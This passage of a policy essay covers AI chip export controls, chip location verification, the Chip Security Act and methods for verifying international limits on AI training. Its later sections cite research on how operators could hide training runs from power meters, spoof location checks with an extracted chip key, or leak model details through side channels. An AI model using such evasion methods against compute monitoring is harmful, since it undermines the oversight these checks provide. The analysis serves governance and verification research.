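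Companies that rarely bought controlled goods or could get ordinary licences quickly had little reason to join, because the programme saved them little work. A company that did want to join also needed its government to admit the American officials. In 2008 the GAO found that the United States and China had still not agreed on how the site reviews would work.

BIS extended the programme to foreign data centres in October 2024 to speed up exports of AI chips and other equipment to buyers it had already approved, according to its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the four government departments judging applications could ask for a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prevented the applicant from sharing it. For a cloud company, a list of potential customers is close to a sales plan, and some of those customers may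 not want a foreign government to know about them. *New Data Center Validated End User Program*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, warned of a considerable application process and continuing reports.

BIS does not appear to have announced any approvals for data centres. The lack of approvals is weak evidence that the disclosures deterred applicants, because BIS rewrote the programme about three months later. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports, divided data centre operators into "universal" and "national" validated end-users. A national validated end-user could publish its corporate address instead of the data centre's, which slightly reduced the burden of disclosure, according to the official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, and never enforced it.

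Older members then lost the benefits of joining. In August 2025, BIS ended the programme for foreign-owned chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* lists four affected factories, including one, owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose membership BIS had never made public. BIS called the programme a loophole and said ending it would put the factories' owners on a par with their competitors. It did not accuse the owners of any misuse. According to press reports, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC later received licences that they would have to renew each year.

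A company deciding whether to accept vetting has to allow for this kind of reversal. If membership is worth 10 a year and the initial disclosures cost 25, the company comes out ahead only in the third year. If the government ends the programme after two years, the company can't take back what it disclosed.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Vetting a buyer doesn't show where the chips go after delivery. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that smugglers often sell them to shell companies in unrestricted countries and then forward them to China or Russia. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, since investigators know only about the smuggling they detect.

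Location verification checks whether an exported chip is where its owner says it is. In the version most researchers favour, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. The limit would be 600 km if the signal travelled at the full speed of light.

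Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, but they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply by fibre. The buyer can delay the reply, which makes the chips seem further away, but can't speed it up. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

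Each reply reveals which chip sent it, that the chip is switched on, and the greatest distance it could be from the server, but not what it is computing. Someone with a complete log of replies from thousands of chips could also work out how large a company's data centre was, when it grew and when it broke down, which would interest a competitor or a foreign military planner. CNAS (2025), a think tank, proposed a narrower check, in which owners would prove only that a chip was not in China. For a data centre in Malaysia, this would reveal much less than its exact location, but would still establish what matters for export controls.

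The method has several technical weaknesses. If a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, a computer near the server could answer in the chip's place. Northern Vietnam is so close to China that a 4-millisecond reply there would not rule out a chip on the other side of the border. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip might be in Shenzhen, in a warehouse, or in a data centre whose owner keeps it off the internet for security.

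### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made the H20 for China by reducing the performance of a more advanced chip to satisfy American export rules. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had described the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

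Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, "kill switches" or spyware, and China published no evidence that they did. But the concern had some basis. A bill to require location checks had been before Congress since May, and in August, news reports said that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers. Those devices were not part of the chips, but a Chinese buyer would have had good reason to inspect anything from the United States more closely.

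Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and asked some of them why they couldn't use Chinese chips instead. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. The government later told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to press reports.

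President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200, which is much faster than the H20. China then reportedly made an exception in January 2026, approving a first batch for a few large internet companies. BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

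The H200 decision is consistent with both the security explanation and industrial policy. The H20 and H200 come from the same company and the same generation of designs, so a government that feared a backdoor in the H20 should also have feared one in the H200. But the H200 is faster and was worth more to Chinese developers, and a buyer may accept a risk for a large benefit that it would refuse for a small one. Industrial policy predicts the same pattern. China's own chips could do much of what the H20 did, so H20 imports would have taken sales from domestic companies, but those companies could not yet match the H200.

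The H20 chips already in China are better evidence of whether officials believed the United States could track the chips or turn them off. Chinese companies had bought very large numbers of them before the dispute. If officials had believed this, the chips already in use should have worried them most, but the government does not seem to have told private companies to disconnect them. Officials' questions to companies about Chinese alternatives also make more sense as industrial policy than as a response to a security risk.

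Purchases were therefore probably discouraged more to promote domestic chips than for security, although there was a real security concern about government and other sensitive uses. The reported approvals went to internet companies, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, a guarantee that Nvidia's chips contained no tracking would have recovered only some of the lost sales.

### The Chip Security Act

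The Chinese regulator had reason to worry about the Chip Security Act. The bill's current draft would require companies that export advanced AI chips to show that nobody had diverted them, whether through facility inspections, company statements or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which methods were acceptable.

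| Method | What the buyer reveals | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company statement | How many chips it has and where it says they are | The buyer or a reseller can lie |
| On-site audit | The chips, and whatever else the auditor sees in the building | Auditors are expensive, and chips can move between visits |
| Timed signal | Each chip's identity, its greatest possible distance and whether it is on | Chips kept offline can't answer |

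The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

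Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that non-American "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia can't easily argue that location checks are infeasible when it can impose them on its own customers. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

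A more serious objection, raised by Nvidia's slogan against backdoors and kill switches, is that foreign customers may avoid chips they think an American official could disable. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

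The group's other replies are better. Companies, not the government, would prove where the chips were. A customer whose data centre had no internet connection could choose periodic audits instead of signals. This would help a bank or defence ministry that fears a network connection more than a visiting auditor, while another customer might prefer signals. But if customers could choose freely, a smuggler would choose whichever check was easiest to fool.

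Audits could be that check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March refers only to "periodic" audits. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can borrow chips for the day or hide evidence. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the point is sound, and it is why nuclear inspectors under the Additional Protocol can arrive at two hours' notice. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules, since the word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits.

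The most detailed assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's CSET published in September 2026. CSET judged each tracking method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed signals and physical inspections met all four tests. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. Signals also expose less of the buyer's business, so the regulator and the buyer both have reason to prefer them. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious cases.

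CSET is cautious about location verification overall. It concludes that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at an affordable but not trivial cost, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that the software could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, though investigating the leads would presumably cost much more.

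It recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A neutral operator would also keep the log of replies away from the chip designer, which would otherwise learn a lot about how its customers use rival products' replacements and expansions. This arrangement would do less to reassure a foreign government, because Beijing, for example, is unlikely to consider an operator neutral if it needs American certification.

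The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. Congress usually passes a defence bill every December, and supporters want to attach the act and two other chip bills to it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that a consensus for limits was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called his first endorsement. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last that supporters needed, with the text of the defence bill due within days. Neither chamber has yet voted on that text.

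One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese buyers could not avoid the ban by accepting location checks, so the package would require new disclosures from them without giving them new access. Disclosure could be worthwhile for buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, because American officials might approve more sales there if they trusted the checks.

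### Who rents the computing power

A company can also use chips in another country over the internet, without importing any. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, including names, addresses and means of payment. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

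Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign providers. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, and the proposal does not seem to have advanced since. Because the rule never took effect, it is not known how many customers would have left.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centres to get a licence if they use advanced American chips to supply significant amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip manufacturers must therefore investigate their customers'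 direct and indirect owners. A data centre that was already supplying such companies has 90 days to get a licence. The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule is mostly about who the customer is, which is less sensitive than what the customer computes. But it makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops use to suggest products, which don't need a licence. A Chinese retailer that wants to use the exception will presumably have to tell the data centre's operator what it is running, and the operator may want proof.

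BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor operating there can import by meeting those requirements. If the Malaysian company complains, it may be objecting more to unequal treatment than to disclosure, in which case a more private customer check would not satisfy it.

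The rule has been in force for just over two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of customers leaving. But data centres, like banks, may drop some lawful customers to avoid the cost of checking them.

### Identity checks for using advanced models

AI developers have introduced identity checks of their own. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to verify themselves before their software could use OpenAI's most advanced models. A representative had to show a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Unverified organisations could still use other models. In February 2026 the company added a separate scheme that let security researchers verify their identity to get fuller help with sensitive cyber work.

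Some developers complained on OpenAI's forum that they did not want to give identity documents to the outside company that checked them. Others were willing, but the system rejected their documents. These complaints show that disclosure is a real burden for some people, but not how many left because of it, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have published figures. Overall user growth can't be used to measure this either, because a developer who refused the check might have stayed with an older OpenAI model, moved to a competitor, or downloaded an open model that needs no identity check.

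The evidence is better for customers whom a developer excluded. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operated. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Those customers could not have stayed by disclosing more, so the figure does not measure how many would have refused to disclose.

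### Signing and refusing the EU's code

Developers faced a choice about disclosure in July 2025, when the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Under the first of its three chapters, on transparency, developers document details such as how they trained a model and how much compute and energy they used, and give some of this information to regulators on request. The second chapter covers copyright. The third applies only to the most capable models, whose developers must assess severe risks and send safety and security reports to the Commission's AI Office.

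More than two dozen companies signed within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developers were on the first list of signatories.

The companies' stated reasons do not fit a simple theory of disclosure costs. Google signed despite saying it worried that some requirements could expose trade secrets. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI accepted the chapter that requires the most sensitive reports to the regulator and rejected the other two, calling the copyright provisions an overreach.

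Fear of lawsuits might still have played a part. Several developers, including Meta, were defending copyright cases over their training data, and written commitments about copyright can help plaintiffs. But the AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documentation whether or not they sign the code, so refusing to sign would not have kept the data secret.

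Signing mainly changes how a company shows that it is obeying the law. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and warned that others might receive more requests for information. A company could therefore end up disclosing more by refusing to sign, so Meta's refusal is poor evidence that disclosure costs were high. Nor do the signatures show that these costs were low, since most of the duties would have applied to the signatories anyway.

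### How voluntary is early access for the US government?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes these events.

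Developers have some reasons to take part even without a threat. Government testers may have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that helps them find dangers the company would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to early testing by a US government institute in August 2024, when nobody had forced a model's withdrawal, so they evidently found the disclosure acceptable. But giving testers access can delay a release, and it lets officials learn what a model can do before competitors or customers know.

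The threat of a forced withdrawal can give even a developer that expects no benefit from the testing a reason to take part. Suppose early access costs the developer 20 and a forced withdrawal would cost it 300. Taking part is worthwhile if refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than about 7 percentage points. After what happened to Anthropic, many developers would probably estimate a larger increase.

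The framework is therefore legally voluntary, but refusing to join could be very expensive for a developer, so a high participation rate would be weak evidence that developers found the disclosures acceptable. The rate itself is also hard to establish. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details, so outsiders can't easily tell what developers have agreed to share or whether any have refused.

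## What checks on AI computing would reveal

Chip buyers and cloud customers have so far faced questions mainly about who they are and where their chips are. An agreement between rival governments would also require finding out what the chips were computing, which is much closer to the secrets that laboratories and armed forces most want to protect.

Daley works through a test case in which the United States and China each promise to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and to let a monitor follow it. The agreement gives each country warning of what the other is about to train, so that neither has to start an emergency programme because of a rumour, but it doesn't limit how powerful their models can become.

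National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if it found discrepancies. Daley leaves other countries out for simplicity, but a real agreement would need cooperation from those that host relevant chips.

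The threshold could be, for example, 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the United States temporarily required companies to report training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. Daley points out that a monitor who discovers a secret run after someone has trained and copied the model can still inform others, but too late to warn them. With runs this short, the secretariat would need a nearly continuous supply of records, which would reveal more than an annual inspection.

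### Four questions for the verifier

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four questions:

1. Did the member produce its declared models in the way it claims? A laboratory could declare a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and carry out one of 5 × 10²⁶.
2. Do the declared models and runs meet the rules? This is fairly easy in Daley's case, where the main duty is to declare the run and admit the monitor. If the agreement also banned dangerous capabilities, the verifier would have to test the model.
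3. Has the member accounted for everything its known data centres do? A laboratory could train a model during hours when it claimed to be serving customers.
4. Does the member have hidden data centres, or chips scattered over many sites that add up to one?

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If the verifier had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build the data centre. Giving the verifier more access to declared laboratories would then reveal more sensitive information without making cheating much riskier.

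Accounting for known data centres is probably the most politically awkward task. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a member would have to show that this work wasn't an undeclared training run.

### What each kind of evidence gives away

| Evidence | What it shows about compliance | Collateral information | Who could exploit it |
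| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts | The most computing a member could do | How fast it is expanding and how often its chips fail | Rival state, competitor |
| Location | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Sites to attack or break into | Rival state, thief |
| Network layout | Whether the chips could work together on one large run | The cluster's design and bottlenecks | Competitor, rival state |
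| Power use | Whether training is under way, and a loose limit on its size | The laboratory's schedule and clues about its models | Competitor, rival state |
| Data traffic | Which computations ran, and when | Customers' requests and business secrets | Thief, competitor, rival state |
| Code | How much computation the declared run needed | Training methods | Competitor, rival state |
| Training data | Whether the run used the declared data | Personal, copyrighted or classified material | Domestic regulator, rival state |
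| Model weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Whether the run produced the declared model, and how that model behaves in tests | The whole product | Thief, competitor, rival state |

Baker and colleagues think declaring what chips are doing is much more sensitive than declaring who owns them, because it would cover a laboratory's models and methods. They admit that an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is fair with regard to secrecy, since large data centres are as visible from space as missile silos. But data centres are easy targets, unlike silos, which were built to survive an attack.

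How much a check reveals also depends on how the information is collected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a location check by signal can reveal only a chip's general area. An auditor who directs an employee with a camera around the building can also check the chip's location, but sees the cabling and cooling as well. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such tours "relatively invasive".

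Data traffic is among the more sensitive things that checks could reveal. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes devices that would record the traffic on a data centre's network, and assumes that the verifier might be a government working with its own companies to steal models, code and data. He still wants evidence detailed enough to identify every computation, because he thinks totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, would not be enough to expose secret development. Daley's agreement is simpler to check than the rules Cankaya considers, which include bans on particular uses of AI, but even a rule about a total requires some evidence of what went into it.

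Searches for hidden data centres expose different secrets, those of chipmakers and their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers using public sources had located the data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The researchers had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, still had no known owner. Identifying those owners would mean disclosing sales records.

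Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of that size would take more than nine months to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but ten such sites working together efficiently could reach it in one month. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a single site would need only a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites will become unworkable before the other checks do.

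### Power readings as evidence and as a leak

Researchers have studied power use more thoroughly than most of the other evidence, and their results show how closely detection and leakage can be connected. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter, outside the operator's control, that reads this rhythm. The meter caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

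An operator could obscure the rhythm by greatly varying the work in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93–267% more computation to get an equally good model.

The rhythm also depends on the size of the model, the layout of the chips and how much data the laboratory processes in each cycle. A competitor couldn't work out any one of these from the rhythm alone, because different combinations can produce the same one. But a competitor that already knew the hardware could rule out some combinations.

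Meters closer to the chip reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current flowing into one Nvidia chip 10 million times a second as it ran and trained 17 models. *Energon* (2025) found that a chip's power use differs clearly between models with different numbers of layers and attention heads, the repeated parts of a language model. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on various kinds of processor recovered weights and users' private inputs. No one appears to have extracted anything so detailed from a meter on a whole building, which records the combined power use of thousands of chips.

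A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements from an older Nvidia chip to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. The strategy they tried hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. If the verifier could impose further restrictions and rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059 times.

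If these figures held for a data centre that could perform 10²⁶ operations a month, a verifier with only the meter couldn't rule out a secret run above the threshold every month. A secret run using the strategy that Kimpson and colleagues tried would take about two and a half months. If the verifier could rerun the work, the figure would be 0.059 and a secret run would take about 17 months. But rerunning the work requires the code and data in some form, which are the most sensitive evidence in the table.

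Even a check based on electrical current can require extra disclosure. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier compares its readings with earlier recordings of the same hardware doing permitted work. A laboratory with an unusual training method would presumably have to supply a recording of the hardware running it.

### How harmless records add up

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a research group estimates a data centre's power, computing capacity and cost by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements, none of which are secret. Using such evidence, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing capacity of one site in Nebraska at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, which could cross the illustrative threshold in about two weeks. It also projects that the site will have more than four times that capacity by the third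 quarter of 2028. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, one firm already sells companies a business intelligence model based partly on satellite images.

Epoch AI can only speculate that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site. The declarations in Daley's case would show who was training there, and combining the declared figures could also reveal how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips. Suppose a laboratory reports a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips over 60 days. That is about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, or 39% of the maximum for a chip capable of 10¹⁵. If the next run uses the same number of operations and chips but takes 45 days, the figure rises to 51%. A competitor would then know that the laboratory had increased its output per chip by a third, and could look for clues about how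 in its recent hires and publications.

The dates of training runs alone would reveal how often a laboratory trains models and, if it usually releases a model three months later, when to expect the next one. A rival state would care more about the country as a whole, and could use outages and idle chips to estimate how much computing the country could redirect in a crisis. If one data centre stopped commercial work whenever tension rose, the rival might guess that an intelligence agency used it.

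Kimpson and colleagues' power simulations show that stored records can reveal more to later analysts. An operator could hide 88% of five-minute observations from simple tests that looked for a fixed rhythm by varying the work, without slowing it down. The newer method follows the rhythm as it drifts, and only extreme variation defeats it. If an operator had handed over a year of readings believing them safe from the simple tests, analysts could use the newer method to extract more from them.

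Some records stop being dangerous as they age. A three-year-old training schedule is of little use to anyone, but a weakness in a data centre's design could last as long as the building. Limiting how long the secretariat could keep its files would help only if members could confirm that it had deleted them.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict data. The restrictions raise doubts about compliance, which lead to domestic demands for stricter checks, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Better data analysis can strengthen this loop, because a government that can't tell what its data would reveal will assume the worst about each request.

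The link between restricted data and doubt has the strongest evidence. The fall from 1.16 to 0.059 measures this link directly, though only for one type of chip. The evidence that governments restrict access because they fear spying is also good, but it comes from weapons inspections rather than checks on AI computing. No government has yet had to answer a request for records like those in Daley's case.

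The effect of better analysis on verification agreements is only partly established. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argued that technologies that improve monitoring don't always make arms control easier, because states also have to weigh the harm from what the technology reveals. The power studies support applying this argument to AI, since the same readings can reveal both a training run and details of the model. But they don't show that the harm grows faster than the benefit as analysis improves. Better analysis could also lead verifiers to demand less. If a slow meter on the building can catch most hidden training within a day, a verifier might accept it in place of something more intrusive.

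Daley's evidence about domestic opponents comes from the nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. The studies of AI computing already contain numbers that could be used in the same way. An opponent could accurately quote the worst-case 1.16, and a supporter the 0.059, from the same paper.

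The full loop is therefore a conjecture, and some of its steps have more support than others. Daley doesn't estimate how strong any step is, and the cycle keeps escalating only if each round of demands provokes at least as much resistance as the last. It could also stabilize, with both governments accepting some doubt and some leakage, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles.

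To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else it could reveal, and let the inspected party confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore anything else they see doesn't meet this standard. Designers would also have to test what information leaks when someone asks the system many questions or combines its answers with other sources.

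A location check can establish that a chip is outside a forbidden country and reveal little else. It is harder to limit what power readings reveal, because the pattern that exposes training also carries clues about the model. Technical methods that report only whether the check was passed, not the readings themselves, could help if they can withstand a hostile state. But these methods cannot stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from satellites and other outside sources.

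### When the leader doesn't want to give warning

Being able to filter what the monitor learns would not help a country that objects to the warning itself. Daley's case depends on both governments preferring to avoid surprises. If the leading country expects its lead to become permanent and decisive, advance notice gives its rival a chance to catch up or interfere. The leader would therefore refuse an agreement that its rival would welcome, even if the monitor learned only that a large run was about to begin. Designers can't remove that disclosure because it is the purpose of the agreement.

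Suppose the leader values warning of its rival's runs at 30 and a permanent lead at 100, but can gain that lead only by keeping its own runs secret. If the checks reveal nothing beyond each side's runs, the leader will join only if it thinks its chance of a permanent lead is below 30%. If they also leak information worth 10, the chance must be below 20%. Checks without that leak would persuade a leader that put the chance at 25% to join, but not one that put it at 60%.

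The leader's estimate may well be wrong. Baker and colleagues expect a given capability to need less computing as chips and algorithms improve, which would make a lead harder to keep. But governments act on what they believe, and a country that has just pulled ahead is likely to be more confident of staying ahead. Daley's agreement is therefore easiest to reach while the two countries are close enough that neither can count on winning.

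## Technical ways to prove compliance while revealing less

A verifier checking whether a training run stayed under a limit needs only a yes or no, not the code, the data or the finished model. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for about three decades. An inspector who measures a warhead's radiation to confirm that it is genuine could also learn about its design, so researchers built sealed instruments that take the measurement and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. Cankaya treats two of these systems, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for checking AI.

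Both sides have difficulty trusting the instrument. The inspected party fears that the instrument will record secrets, and the verifier fears that it will show a pass whatever it measures. According to Cankaya, the only electronic systems researchers have managed to build that both sides could trust were extremely simple. But re-running part of a large AI model requires some of the most complex chips in existence.

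Most methods proposed for AI rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash or find a second file with the same hash. A laboratory can therefore give the verifier the hash of a record and keep the record itself. If the verifier later asks to check the record, the laboratory can't substitute a different one.

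*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), needing research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table uses these ratings where they apply.

| Method | What goes in | What the verifier learns | Whom each side must trust | Readiness in 2026 |
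| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Attestation:** the chip signs a statement about what it ran | Code, data and model, in a protected part of the chip | Whatever the statement covers | Both sides: the chip's designer and factory. The verifier: that the owner can't extract the signing key | Needs research and development for use between rival states, though commercial versions exist |
| **Network recorder:** a device hashes a data centre's traffic | All traffic in and out | Hashes, and when they arrived | Its own equipment, guards, and simple optical parts that both can inspect | Designed but not built |
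| **Re-running a sample** of the declared work | Code, data and model for the chosen pieces | A pass or fail for each piece | Its own computer in a shared cluster, and guards | Needs research and development |
| **Power and other sensors** | Physical readings | Whether training is under way, and a loose limit on its size | The verifier: the meter. The inspected party: whoever holds the readings | Deployable for rough checks, near-term for identifying AI work |
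| **Zero-knowledge proof:** a proof that a claim is true which reveals nothing else | Code, data and model, on the inspected party's own machines | That the claim is true | Nobody's hardware, but the mathematics must hold | Works for modest models at a very high cost |

### Chips that sign a statement

Nvidia fuses a secret key into its H100 chips. When the chip starts, it accepts only built-in software that Nvidia has signed. It can then run a program in an isolated area that the data centre's owner can't look into, and use the key to sign a report of what it ran. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip.

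A laboratory could use this to show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular safety test, without handing over the model. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

Companies already use the technology to protect their data from the cloud provider that owns the chips. Rival states would find it much harder to trust. A Chinese laboratory would have to believe that the American designer had left no backdoor, which Chinese regulators already doubt. American officials would have to believe that a government with physical access to the chip could not extract the key, which would let it sign any statement.

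Similar technology has a poor security record. Ansari points to SGX, a protected area in Intel's ordinary processors, which researchers broke repeatedly with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. In April 2026, Ansari judged that the protected areas on AI chips were better suited to checking a single chip than a training run across thousands. Ansari quotes an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop stronger designs for metering and enforcement, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If the work began now, such chips would come into wide use between 2032 and 2034.

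### Recording traffic without a shared chip

Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner because data centres can add them to their existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would record all data entering and leaving a data centre, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

Every cable to the outside world passes through the gateway. It overwrites the technical labels that the laboratory could otherwise set freely and releases the data on a fixed schedule, so neither labels nor timing can easily carry a message. A processor supplied by the verifier then hashes the contents, which stay with the laboratory, and sends out only the hashes.

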